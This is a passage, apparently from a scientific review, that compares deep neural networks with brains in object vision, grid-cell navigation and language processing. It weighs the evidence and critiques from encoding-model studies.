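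| Make the outline of a camel's silhouette jagged, or rearrange its parts | Cope better with the jagged outline | Cope better with the rearranged parts |
| Move one line of a simple figure from above its neighbour to below it | See a different figure | Treat it as the same figure |
| Surround two slightly offset lines with a square, then add more squares beside it | Find the offset harder to judge with one square, but easier again with several | Show no such recovery |

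All four differences suggest that people rely on the overall arrangement of a shape, while the networks rely on local detail. The networks also misclassify adversarial images, which researchers design to cause errors. Some of these images look like meaningless patterns to people, but a network classifies them as familiar objects with over 99% confidence.

Two replies defend the networks. One of them, *Let's move forward* (2023), from researchers behind Brain-Score, a public ranking of networks by how well they match brains and behaviour, objects that Bowers and colleagues offer no alternative. This is not quite fair, because they point to models that recognise objects from simple parts and the relations between them, and these models explain several of the psychological findings. But the models can't take photographs as input, so nobody can test them on ordinary seeing. So far no theory of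 vision handles both photographs and laboratory figures, though one eventually should.

Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis but a language*, argue that each network is a separate hypothesis, so the failure of one does not count against the rest. This matters for the table, which describes networks from before 2023. Bowers and colleagues themselves report that a network trained on 400 million images recognised degraded pictures better than earlier ones, though its errors were still unlike people's. But if each network is a separate hypothesis, a success is also evidence only for the network that achieved it, and the general claim that "neural networks see as we do" has no evidence behind it.

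### Predicting a monkey's vision from captions

Conwell, McMahon and colleagues (2025), in *Monkey See, Model Knew*, tried to predict visual responses with language models that received no pictures at all. Four people and six macaques looked at the same 1,000 photographs. For each photograph, the language models processed five captions that people had written, and the researchers used the average of the resulting activations to predict the brain's response. These are the average correlations:

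| Area | Vision models | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| High-level visual cortex, people | 0.365 | 0.332 |
| IT, macaques | 0.441 | 0.338 |
| Early visual cortex, people | 0.335 | 0.178 |
| V1, one macaque | 0.341 | 0.107 |

Some researchers took the human result as a sign that language reshapes how we see. Macaques have no language, so this can't explain the result in macaques, and Conwell and colleagues think it is probably wrong for people too. They suggest that captions and high-level vision both reflect which things occur together in the world, which fits the Platonic hypothesis well.

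The people who wrote the captions had already recognised what was in the photographs, so the language models performed none of the steps from light to object. If such a model can still predict IT fairly well, a good prediction of IT is poor evidence that a vision network performs those steps as the brain does. The low scores for V1 do at least show that the method can't fit just anything.

### Predicting the network from the brain

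An encoding model can ignore any part of a network that doesn't help predict neural activity. Suppose a network has only two units. Unit A responds to animals and unit B to outdoor scenes, and we record one neuron that responds to animals.

| Picture | Neuron (spikes per second) | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog outdoors | 30 | 3 | 2 |
| Dog indoors | 30 | 3 | 0 |
| Chair outdoors | 10 | 1 | 2 |
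| Chair indoors | 10 | 1 | 0 |

The formula 10 × A + 0 × B predicts the neuron perfectly, so the network scores 100%. In the other direction, dividing the neuron's rate by 10 gives unit A exactly, but the neuron contains no information about unit B. The best guess for B is its average, 1, which explains none of its variation. The reverse score is 100% for A and 0% for B, or 50% on average. If an engineer adds eight more units like B, the forward score stays at 100% while the reverse score falls to 10%.

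Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar of York University in Toronto developed this reverse test for real networks and published it in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2026. According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), the pictures were 1,320 natural or realistic synthetic images of ten objects, including a bear, a face, a chair and a plane, against various backgrounds. Another 300 showed the same objects as outlines, drawings or other artistic variations. An earlier conference version, *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025), reports that electrodes recorded from 288 sites across IT in two macaques, that the monkeys had to tell the objects apart two at a time, making 45 tasks, and that 80 people provided data on human performance.

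The networks predicted IT about as well as earlier work suggested they would, with the best explaining roughly 50% of the variation. But according to the preprint *Reverse Predictivity*, the neurons could not predict many of the networks' units. The same asymmetry appeared in AlexNet, an early convolutional network, and in a vision transformer. Predictions between two monkeys' neurons worked about equally well in both directions, so the method does not always produce an asymmetry between two visual systems. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) also argues for mapping in both directions, because researchers could do so with any two animals.

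Muzellec and Kar also compared the tenth of the units that were best predicted from IT activity with the tenth that were worst predicted. The best-predicted units more accurately predicted which objects people and monkeys would confuse or tell apart. The test shows that the unpredictable units exist, but not how much a network relies on them, so it does not establish Kar's conclusion that networks solve the task partly by means the brain does not use. To measure that reliance, researchers would have to switch the units off and see whether the network still recognises objects. Some of the units could also have counterparts outside IT, or in neurons that the electrodes missed.

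*Reverse Predictivity* reports that the asymmetry depends on how many independent dimensions a network's activity has, what its developers trained it to do, and whether they made it robust to adversarial images. In a talk summary, *Reverse Predictivity at CIAN Postdoctoral Seminar*, Muzellec adds that larger networks and networks optimised for a single task score higher on forward prediction but lower on reverse prediction. Adding units to the toy network also lowered its reverse score, although its forward score, already perfect, could not rise. Ranking networks by forward prediction alone may therefore favour those with the most extra components.

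Even parts that look the same in a brain and a network may not correspond. The human visual cortex has areas that prefer faces, bodies or places, and trained networks develop units with the same preferences. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity* (2026) reports that networks could still predict the matching brain areas after all those units were removed, and that the units alone were not enough to predict them. *The macaque IT cortex but not current artificial vision networks* (Yakubovskaya, Ramezanpour and colleagues, 2026) reports that the inferior temporal (IT) cortex also differs from current networks in how it encodes an object's position, because only IT uses coordinates that match where a viewer perceives the object to be.

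### Signals that travel backwards

Most vision networks are feedforward, so activity passes once from the first layer to the last. But the visual cortex is recurrent. Its areas connect back to earlier areas, and neurons within an area connect to one another, so activity keeps changing after the first wave has reached IT. If a fence hides half of a dog, the first wave might pick up only patches of fur, and later activity could use the guess "dog" to group them.

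Fide, Muzellec and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT*, recorded from IT in two macaques (155 and 109 sites) while the monkeys either just looked at 1,320 pictures or had to identify the objects in them. The 38 networks they tested predicted IT slightly less well during the task, even though the networks had been trained to recognise objects. The drop was much larger for responses 170 to 200 milliseconds after the picture appeared than for those at 70 to 100 milliseconds, which is what missing recurrence would produce. Responses during the task also predicted the monkeys' accuracy better than responses during passive viewing did. The difference between the two conditions was modest, though, so the usual recordings of monkeys just looking at pictures still capture much of what IT does.

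A feedforward network can imitate a few rounds of recurrence by adding a layer for each round. Its outputs might then match the brain's, but it would use new units for each round, while the brain reuses the same neurons. Whether that counts as a different mechanism depends on the level of detail at which we compare the two systems. Damage should affect them differently, because losing one neuron disturbs every round, while losing one unit disturbs only one.

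Recurrent networks can also help explain how neurons in the visual cortex are wired. *Prediction of future input explains lateral connectivity in primary visual cortex* (2025) compares several models of V1 in mice. A recurrent network trained to predict its upcoming visual input reproduced the pattern of sideways connections between neurons better than the other models did. It predicted the neurons' activity only moderately well (a correlation of 0.24, against 0.19 for a simple baseline), but a match in wiring is closer to a shared mechanism than a match in activity alone.

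### Attempts to close the gap

The most direct remedy is to train networks on what people look at. The "neural harmonizer" that Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues used adds a penalty to the usual loss:

loss = labelling error + λ × (difference between the network's map and people's map)

The maps show how much each part of a picture matters for the decision. The human maps come from ClickMe, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers trained six networks this way, using human maps for 200,000 pictures. All types of network they had tested before showed a trade-off between labelling accuracy and the match with IT. The harmonized networks did not show this trade-off, and they predicted IT significantly better than the best of the others.

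This suggests that training was the main obstacle, since the architectures were ordinary. The result doesn't support the idea that hard tasks alone lead to the brain's solution, because people had to show these networks where to look. Linsley, Feng and Serre hope to do without such help by training large networks on something closer to an infant's experience, in which objects move and turn as the viewer moves around them. Smaller attempts of this kind have had mixed results.

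Kar's group has instead changed the training goal. In *Distinct contributions of memorability and object recognition to the representational goals*, Ziaee, Ahuja and colleagues trained networks to judge both what a picture shows and how memorable it is, since IT carries information about both. These networks had fewer units without a counterpart in IT. According to Muzellec's talk summary, training on several goals also improved prediction in both directions between networks and IT.

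Researchers have also begun to compare how the two systems change as they learn. Kar, Lynn Sörensen and James DiCarlo trained monkeys and a network with a brain-like architecture to identify the same new objects. As the network improved, it reorganised in ways that closely paralleled the changes in the monkeys' brains, according to York University's *Learning to identify new objects reshapes parts of the brain research finds* (2026). If the network resembled a trained monkey's IT only by chance, there would be no particular reason to expect the two to change in similar ways.

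## Keeping track of position in space

Research on vision mostly compares brains and networks by how well one predicts the other. Research on navigation has tested the more specific claim that networks trained to track their own position develop an unusual kind of cell found in mammals.

An animal that forages in the dark can still head straight home if it keeps adding up its own movements. After walking 3 metres east and 4 metres north, for example, it is 5 metres from its nest. Neuroscientists call this path integration, and the rule is simple:

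new position = old position + movement

It is harder to see how neurons could carry out this rule. If g(x) is the pattern of activity at position x, a movement of Δx must turn g(x) into g(x + Δx), wherever the animal is.

### Place cells and grid cells

In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky described place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that each fire when the animal is in one or a few particular places. Nautilus' *How Animals Navigate Darkness* (2025) explains that they fire there even when the animal can't see its surroundings. In 2005 Torkel Hafting and colleagues reported grid cells in the medial entorhinal cortex, which sends signals to the hippocampus. A grid cell fires at many places arranged in a hexagonal pattern, each with six neighbours at the same distance. Grid cells belong to modules, and the cells in a module share one pattern, shifted by a different amount for each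 cell. A rat has a handful of modules with different spacings.

This seems an odd way to record a position, since a single grid cell cannot distinguish between the many places where it fires. Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, explain its advantage. Take a corridor with 15 positions, numbered 0 to 14. Place cells with one location each would need 15 cells to cover it. Two modules, one repeating every 3 positions and the other every 5, need only eight:

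| Position | Active cell in the module of 3 | Active cell in the module of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 2 |
| 8 | 2 | 3 |
| 9 | 0 | 4 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 |

Every position has its own combination, and a step forward always advances each module by one cell. Cells that fired at several random places could record even more positions, but the brain would have to learn a separate rule for each combination.

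Neuroscientists also have a fairly detailed account of how the brain carries out the update. In the leading theory, the continuous attractor network, connections between the cells of a module keep a bump of activity stable. Each cell in a second group fires only when the animal is at a point on the grid and facing a particular direction. It connects back to a grid cell one step further in that direction, so when the animal moves north, the north-facing cells push the bump north. Researchers have measured connections between the two groups that match this shifted pattern. When another team disrupted grid cells in mice but left other spatial cells intact, the mice became worse at path integration.

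### The networks of 2018

In *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, Cueva and Wei (2018) trained a network of 100 units to track a simulated animal's position. The network received the animal's speed and direction and had to output its two coordinates. Training also penalised large weights and high activity. Some units learned to fire in a regular lattice, while others fired along a wall or in parallel bands. Neuroscientists have reported all these types in rodents. The wall units appeared before the grid-like units, which is roughly the order in which the cells mature in young rats. But in square rooms the lattices were rectangular, whereas real grid cells usually keep their hexagonal pattern. Cueva and Wei wondered whether rats raised in a single square room would also have square grids.

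In the same year, Andrea Banino and colleagues trained a larger network to output the activity of simulated place cells, and reported hexagonal grids in its activity. They wrote in *Nature* that grid-like representations "emerge in a generic network trained to path integrate". Optimisation appeared to have reproduced a biological mechanism, as the match between vision networks and the visual cortex had suggested it did for vision.

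### Eleven thousand more networks

In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) tested how often this happens by training more than 11,000 networks to path-integrate in a simulated arena 2.2 metres square. They varied the architecture, the type of unit, the training algorithm and the form of the output. Most networks learned to locate the animal to within 10 centimetres, but very few developed grids, even though a network passed if just one unit scored above a threshold for hexagonal symmetry. The search also concentrated on settings that had produced grids before, so it probably overstated how common they are.

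Whether grids appeared depended most on the readout target, the form in which the network had to output its position. Grids did not appear when the target was a pair of coordinates, or a set of simulated place cells that each fired in a simple bump around one location. They appeared when each bump was surrounded by a ring of inhibition, and only for particular versions of that shape. Real place cells show no such ring. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that several papers described one formula for this shape while their code used another, and that the published formula did not produce grids.

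Even the successful networks lacked important features of the brain's system. They developed one module instead of several. The width of the hat determined the spacing of the grid, so the researchers had in effect chosen the spacing themselves. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the simulated place cells firing fields of varied sizes, and several fields per cell, as real place cells have, the networks tracked position just as well but the grids disappeared.

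Networks of this kind had nonetheless predicted activity in the entorhinal cortex of mice nearly as well as activity from other mice did. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that the networks succeeded because their activity varied in many independent dimensions, which gives a linear fit more signals to combine. Among the designs they checked, those with more dimensions did predict the mouse activity better. They caution that this is not yet strong evidence, though other groups found the same relationship in vision and hearing.

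### When theory predicts a grid

Three years before the critique, the defenders had published a theory of when grids should appear in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells*. *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, 2023) gives the full version. A network must build the target place cells out of the activity of its hidden units. If the targets are hat-shaped, the most useful hidden patterns are waves across the room with one particular spacing, and all directions are about equally good. Without further constraints, the units mix these waves into irregular blotches. If the target bumps are broad compared with the room, the waves line up with the walls and give square grids like those of Cueva and Wei.

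Hexagons appear when the units' activity cannot be negative, as is true of a neuron's firing rate. The best pattern then combines three waves:

g(x) = cos(k₁·x) + cos(k₂·x) + cos(k₃·x), where k₁ + k₂ + k₃ = 0

Each k gives the direction and spacing of one wave. The three k vectors have equal lengths, so they add up to zero only if they point 120 degrees apart, and the peaks of the combined pattern then form a hexagonal grid. The sum of the three waves ranges from −1.5 to 3, whereas the sum of two waves at right angles ranges from −2 to 2. The hexagonal pattern has tall peaks and shallow troughs, so it loses less when activity cannot be negative.

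Sorscher and colleagues tested the theory on three network designs, and the conditions that produced square, irregular or hexagonal patterns were the same in all three. They also criticised the earlier network of Banino and colleagues, because its units scored no higher for hexagonal symmetry than smoothed random noise and it usually stopped tracking the simulated animal when the animal walked out through a removed wall. But one of Sorscher and colleagues' designs produced hexagons without doing any path integration. The theory therefore explains how the targets and the ban on negative activity produce grids, but not why path integration should produce them.

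Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues make this objection in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023). They say the defenders had replied that the theory already contained the critique's results, and had released new code that produced lattices from simple bumps. Those lattices were square, and they vanished when the critics reduced dropout (randomly switching off units during training) or changed the learning rate, although path integration was unaffected. The theory also predicted too many successes. In a dense search within the range where the theory allows grids, only one run in 1,086 beat the standard hat-shaped target, and two runs that differed from that run only in their random starting point failed.

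The critics seem right about their main claim, since thousands of networks learned to path-integrate without forming grids. Their objection that grids require precise settings is weaker because, as Dorrell and Whittington remark, the brain could use those settings. A stronger objection is that the settings include place cells of a kind nobody has observed.

### Resemblances found and resemblances predicted

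A resemblance that researchers find after trying many designs is weaker evidence than one they predict in advance. Suppose a network that works quite differently from the brain has a 2% chance of developing grid-like units by luck. If researchers train one network and it develops them, the result could favour a shared mechanism by as much as 50 to 1. But if they try 100 independent versions and report the best, the chance of at least one lucky success is

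1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

and the result favours a shared mechanism by less than 1.2 to 1. Nobody has to act in bad faith for this to happen. Researchers who already know what a grid cell looks like will naturally keep adjusting a network that doesn't have any.

The attractor theory has a better record. It predicted that two cells in a module would keep the same relationship in every environment and every state of the animal, and that a module's activity would lie on a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Later experiments confirmed both predictions. But theorists had wired the attractor models by hand, so this is not a success for learning. Sorscher and colleagues found a torus in their trained network without having built one in, though this is weaker evidence than it first seems, because any set of shifted copies of one grid traces out a torus. The network's patterns also stayed stable when the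 animal stood still, as path integration requires.

The critics later came closer to an advance prediction. In 2022 they listed properties that might be enough to produce grids, including the capacity to encode a huge number of positions and resistance to errors. They then trained networks without position targets, using training goals based on such properties, and obtained several modules of grid cells. Grid cells were already well known, so this too tested an explanation and was not a discovery. Redman, Acosta and colleagues report that networks that track several moving agents develop weaker grid cells and stronger wall cells. Experimenters could still look for the same shift in animals that keep track of companions, and finding it would be much better evidence than another network that develops grid cells.

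### Similar cells, different circuits

Path integration does turn out to matter, though not in the way the 2018 papers suggested. Dorrell and Whittington worked out the best way for a small number of neurons to record position, given nonnegative activity:

| How the code must distinguish positions | Without path integration | With path integration |
|---|---|---|
| By a linear readout | Place cells with one location each | One grid module |
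| By a nonlinear readout | Place cells with several scattered locations | Several grid modules |

If neurons are plentiful, ordinary place cells are best in every case. Theories that leave out path integration can produce hexagons, but these point in different directions, unlike those in a real module. Adding path integration aligns them. Dorrell and Whittington know of only two models in which several aligned modules emerge as the best solution, their own and that of Schaeffer and colleagues.

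Even a network with convincing grid cells may not use them as the brain does. In *Unfolding the Black Box of Recurrent Neural Networks for Path Integration*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2025) cut connections between groups of units in a trained network to see how information flowed. The animal's velocity went first to band cells, which fire in parallel stripes and each track movement along one direction. Grid cells came later and provided the final position. Other researchers had found that such networks can path-integrate without their grid cells. In the attractor theory, by contrast, grid cells integrate velocity. No trained network has yet reproduced the theory's direction-sensitive cells. Dorrell and Whittington conclude that the brain and standard trained networks seem to use fundamentally different mechanisms.

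Chu and colleagues suggest instead that neuroscientists may have the brain's circuit wrong, and propose a model in which band cells send input to grid cells. Disrupting grid cells would impair navigation in either model, so the mouse experiment is not evidence for one over the other. The measured connections fit the attractor theory better.

Some recent work avoids the disputed targets. In *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026), a network learns to predict its next sensory observation from distorted earlier ones and signals about its own movement. Each unit can only excite or only inhibit the others, like a real neuron. Both grid and place cells appear, but place cells dominate under some settings, so the outcome still depends on design. *Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive Coding* (2025) goes further, calling hexagonal grids a "convergent solution" to predicting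 future sensations. That claim is hard to reconcile with how easily the grids disappear.

### Attention and the hippocampus

*Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation* (Whittington, Warren and Behrens, 2021) compares equations instead of cells. It starts from the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine, a model of the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex that learns to predict what an animal will see next. Suppose you see a cat, step north to a dog, east to a frog, south to a pig, and then west. You should expect to see the cat, even if you have never gone west from the pig, because the four steps bring you back to where you started.

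The model has a location code g, which a learned matrix updates after each movement, and a memory that stores each sight x together with the location where it occurred. To make a prediction, it updates g and retrieves the sights stored with similar locations. In simplified form, with each τ standing for an earlier moment and α for a constant:

retrieved sight = α × Σ (g_now · g_τ) x_τ

This is the attention formula without the softmax, with the current location as the query, past locations as the keys and past sights as the values.

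The derivation simplifies the original model by using one retrieval step instead of repeated steps and by leaving out the nonlinear function applied to the result. It also treats two further weightings as constant, on the grounds that some memories would otherwise always be favoured. The transformer must be changed so that its queries and keys depend only on position, its values depend only on what the animal senses, and it computes positions from movements instead of receiving fixed ones. Ordinary language models do not meet these conditions.

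The modified transformer developed position codes resembling grid and band cells, but Whittington and colleagues base their claim on the mathematics, not this resemblance. That avoids the main weakness of the grid-cell studies, but it links transformers to a model of the hippocampus, and that model may be wrong. One of the original model's predictions has held up. When an animal enters a new environment, its place cells tend to shift their firing to locations that fit the firing of particular grid cells. In the transformer version, the units that resemble place cells shift at random, so Whittington and colleagues suggest that the hippocampus contains a second group of cells that keep their relationship to the grid cells. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026), which also compares attention to hippocampal memory, describes the analogy as functional, not anatomical.

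People with severe damage to the hippocampus can still speak and understand speech, so the hippocampus can't be performing the function of attention in language. Whittington and colleagues suggest that the cortex might carry out a similar operation using short-term memory, with grammar in place of a room's layout, but they did not test this.

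## Processing and acquiring language

A small set of brain areas called the language network does much of the processing when people talk or read. To find it in one person, researchers look for areas that respond more to sentences than to lists of made-up words. These areas lie mostly in the frontal and temporal lobes, usually on the left side. Wolna, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *The Extended Language Network*, scanned 772 people and found 17 more areas that respond to both speech and writing, but even this wider network takes up less than 5% of the brain's grey matter. Children have the left-sided pattern by age four, according to *Precision fMRI reveals that the language network exhibits adult-like left-hemispheric lateralization*, which compared 273 children with 107 adults.

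The language network does little when people reason. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning reveals that the language of thought*, had people in a scanner work out the rule that turns one list of numbers into another, such as 5, 7 into 7, 5, 7. The language network responded only slightly more during this task than when people applied a rule they already knew. Logic problems written in words activated it, since people had to read them, but hard problems activated it no more than easy ones.

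Kean and colleagues also tested two people with severe aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage. Both had great difficulty working out who did the splashing in sentences like "The diver splashed the dolphin", yet one found 19 of 25 number rules and the other 39 of 40, which is normal. Two patients is a very small sample, and the result doesn't show whether language helps children learn to reason. Some neuroscientists also think the case for a separate language network relies too heavily on fMRI.

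In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues (2023) used this separation to distinguish formal from functional competence. Formal competence is knowing the rules and patterns of a language, such as which verb form goes with which subject. Functional competence is using language in the world, which also requires knowledge, reasoning and a sense of what other people think. A model could resemble the brain in its formal competence without resembling it in its functional competence.

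### Anticipating the next word

In 1980 Marta Kutas and Steven Hillyard recorded the brain waves of people reading sentences like "He spread the warm bread with socks". The odd last word produced a distinctive response about 400 milliseconds later. Readers also slow down at unexpected words. Researchers measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal, which equals a language model's loss on that word.

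Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 language models with brain recordings in 2021. In one set of recordings, the best model predicted nearly all the variation that could be predicted given the noise, and models that were better at predicting the next word generally matched the brain better. In 2022 Ariel Goldstein and colleagues studied nine people with epilepsy who listened to a half-hour podcast with electrodes on the surface of their brains. Brain activity just before a word began seemed to carry information about that word. *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain* (Caucheteux, Gramfort and King, 2023) reports that, in recordings of 304 people listening to stories, a model's activations matched brain activity better when combined with information about words further ahead. Many researchers concluded that brains and language models resemble each other because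 both work by predicting what comes next.

Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, offer a different explanation for the match between language models and the brain. To predict text well, a model has to learn many features of language, including word meanings, grammar and topic. A brain needs those features too to understand a story, whether or not it predicts anything. If shared prediction caused the match, the representations that best predict future words should also match the brain best. Antonello and Huth point out that, within one language model, those representations match the brain less well than others do.

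The evidence from brain activity before a word has a similar weakness. In ordinary speech, each word is related to the words before it. After "bread and", the brain is still responding to "bread", and that response is correlated with "butter" whether or not the brain predicts it. *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?* (Antonello, 2026) discusses an experiment in which Schönmann and colleagues replaced brain activity with signals that cannot predict anything, such as the sound of the speech itself, and found the same supposed signs of prediction. People may still anticipate words, as the response to "socks" suggests, but natural stories are a poor way to show it.

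Two other studies from 2026 distinguish more directly between predicting words and predicting brain activity. Proietti, Capobianco and Toneva (2026), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution*, used brain recordings from eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* and identified which earlier words five language models relied on. The models relied mainly on grammatical cues and on words at the very start and end of the passage to predict the next word, while meaning and story content mattered more for predicting the readers' brain activity. The two sets of important words overlapped little. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) covers listeners of Mandarin, English and French. The models predicted brain activity in all three languages, but surprisal could not explain why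 some layers predicted it better than others.

### Simple features behind high scores

Some of the early scores were also too high because of how researchers had split their data. Brain responses measured with fMRI change slowly, so the response to the third sentence of a passage resembles the responses to the second and fourth. If the third sentence is in the test set and its neighbours are in the training set, an encoding model can score well by detecting that the sentences belong together and interpolating between the neighbours' responses, without using any information about language.

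Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, tested this on the recordings Schrimpf's group had used. When they randomly divided sentences between fitting and testing, a feature that only marked which sentences were close together in time predicted the recordings better than the language models did. They then assigned each stretch of text entirely to fitting or to testing. In the recordings of people reading short passages, sentence length, sentence position and fixed representations of word meaning, with each pronoun replaced by what it referred to, accounted for most of what the trained models could predict. Sentence structure added only a little.

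In 2025 Nima Hadidi and colleagues extended the criticism in *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains Emerge From Fragile Methods and Overlooked Confounds*. Once they had corrected the scoring, simple features such as a word's position and the rate at which words arrived competed well with trained language models and fully accounted for the success of untrained ones. A study that reports a high score without checking such features has not yet shown that language contributes to the score, though the models' activations may still contain something brain-like.

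### Alignment over the course of training

One way to find out what drives the match is to follow it as a model learns. In *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) compared eight models of different sizes, saved at 34 points during training on about 300 billion tokens, with five sets of brain recordings. They tested each model on stories or topics left out of the fitting. This stricter test halved the trained models' raw scores on the recordings of people reading passages on 24 topics.

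The models' match with the brain barely changed over the first 128 million training tokens, rose steeply, peaked at around 8 billion and then levelled off. Grammatical ability followed a similar curve, while scores on reasoning and world knowledge kept rising long after the match had stopped improving. Better next-word prediction went with a better match only up to about 2 billion tokens. AlKhamissi and colleagues conclude that the brain's language network mainly handles formal competence, and that models go on to learn abilities that the network does not handle.

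Two details weaken this conclusion. First, the match began to rise before the grammar scores did, so grammar may not have caused the first part of the rise. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that the grammar tests miss gradual progress because they mark each answer right or wrong. Second, untrained models reached about half the trained models' score. The best untrained design combined attention with information about word position, which AlKhamissi and colleagues take as a sign that combining words over time makes a network more brain-like. But position is also one of the simple features that Feghhi and Hadidi found help explain such scores.

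Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier (2026), in *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations*, avoid some of these problems by comparing the two halves of the brain. They used brain recordings of people listening to *The Little Prince* for over an hour and a half, and ten versions of the language model OLMo-2 saved during training. Early versions predicted activity on the left and right sides about equally well. After around 10 billion training tokens, the model became clearly better at predicting the left side. At about the same point, it began to assign higher probability to grammatical sentences than to ungrammatical ones and to write well-formed text. Its progress in arithmetic, matching brackets, science questions and common-sense reasoning did not follow the same curve as the left-side advantage.

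Many abilities improve during training, so two curves can rise together by chance. The French and Chinese results make coincidence less likely here. OLMo-2 learned mostly from English, so it acquired French and Chinese grammar later and more slowly, and the left-right difference in French and Chinese listeners also appeared later. In the cerebellum, where language areas lie on the right, the difference was reversed, as expected. Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier warn against concluding that grammar produces the whole match, because Carina Kauf and colleagues had earlier found that changing a sentence's meaning reduced the match more than scrambling its word order did.

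All these comparisons are correlational. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) intervened on the models themselves. They trained versions of three small models, BERT, GPT-2 and Llama, to keep predicting words well while losing the information that predicted readers' brain activity. Control models had the same training, but with the brain scans in the wrong order. On more than 200 language tasks, the models that had lost this information did worse overall. But the results for GPT-2 were mixed, and the average differences within each subfield, such as syntax or meaning, were not statistically significant.

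The experiment makes it less likely that the match between models and brains depends only on sentence length and similar superficial features, since losing those should not hurt a model's language performance much. But it is still weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because any system that understands a story needs to know what the words mean. Removing information about meaning would damage both the match and the performance, even if brains and models process that information in quite different ways.

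### Grammar and reasoning in separate circuits

Grammar and reasoning use different parts of the brain. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) examines whether they also use different parts of a language model. The researchers gave six models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, 46 tasks involving language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For each task, the researchers estimated which neurons mattered most to the answer and selected the top 0.1%.

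Tasks of the same kind shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, while tasks of different kinds shared 3.0%. Han and colleagues then disrupted the neurons by giving them the activity they would have had in the other problem of the pair. Disrupting the neurons for one language task reduced accuracy on other language tasks by 20.4%, but on reasoning tasks by less than 0.5%. Some theorists think the brain specialises to save energy, because specialising lets it leave unneeded areas quiet. Nothing in a language model's training rewards quiet neurons, so saving energy cannot be the only reason for specialisation.

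The division does not fully match the brain's. Han and colleagues group logic with arithmetic and computer code, assuming that one brain network handles all three, and the models' neurons largely fit this grouping. But Kean and colleagues found that deduction from premises uses areas outside that network. If the models do group logic with arithmetic, they differ from people in this respect. Separate locations are also weak evidence about procedure, because two systems can divide tasks in the same way and still carry them out by different methods.

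An earlier comparison had found a much weaker division. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, looked for whole circuits in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Circuits for two different grammatical tasks typically shared 15% of their connections, only slightly more than the 11% shared by circuits for a grammatical and a non-grammatical task. The brain's language network, by contrast, responds to all kinds of grammatical processing. But when used for other tasks, the models' grammatical circuits did better on grammatical tasks than on non-grammatical ones.

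The two groups studied models of different sizes and counted different things, so their results do not strictly contradict each other. The method also matters a lot. *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) identified units in 18 models that respond more to sentences than to lists of non-words, and showed that switching them off badly damages the models' language. Hanna and colleagues reply that this procedure tends to pick units with unusually strong activity, and that setting such units to zero would damage almost any ability. Han and colleagues use a gentler method, which substitutes activity from a similar problem instead of setting it to zero.

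### The keys on the cabinet

Researchers often test whether a model has learned some grammar by putting a distracting noun between a subject and its verb, such as the singular "cabinet" in "The keys on the cabinet are rusty". A system that had only learned which words tend to be neighbours would choose "is" instead of "are". A whole clause can also separate the subject from its verb, as in "The book that I like is poor". People sometimes make agreement mistakes too.

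Tal Linzen, Emmanuel Dupoux and Yoav Goldberg introduced this test for neural networks in 2016. The recurrent networks of the time made few errors overall, but many more when a distracting noun came between the subject and the verb, especially if they had learned only by predicting words. Two years later, Kristina Gulordava and colleagues tested better recurrent networks in Italian, English, Hebrew and Russian. Their test sentences included nonsense such as "The colorless green ideas I ate with the chair sleep furiously", where meaning gives no clue to the verb form. The networks still predicted the right form reliably, and in Italian they did nearly as well as people.

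There is also causal evidence for modern models. Hanna and colleagues ran a model on "The keys on the cabinet" but gave everything outside a small circuit the activity it would have had for "The key on the cabinet". On average, a circuit with 0.71% of the model's connections preserved at least 85% of its preference for the plural verb. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) found that agreement between subject and verb shares units with other kinds of agreement, such as that between "these" and "books". This suggests that the models have something like a general category of agreement, not just a separate mechanism for each construction.

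Pereira's small model had already undermined Chomsky's claim that a statistical model could not distinguish new grammatical sentences from new ungrammatical ones, and these results refute it. Chomsky also objected that probabilities describe speech rather than the system in the speaker's head. The circuits partly answer this objection, because researchers can now identify an internal system that produces the probabilities, alter it and observe the grammar change. This does not establish whether a speaker's head contains the same system.

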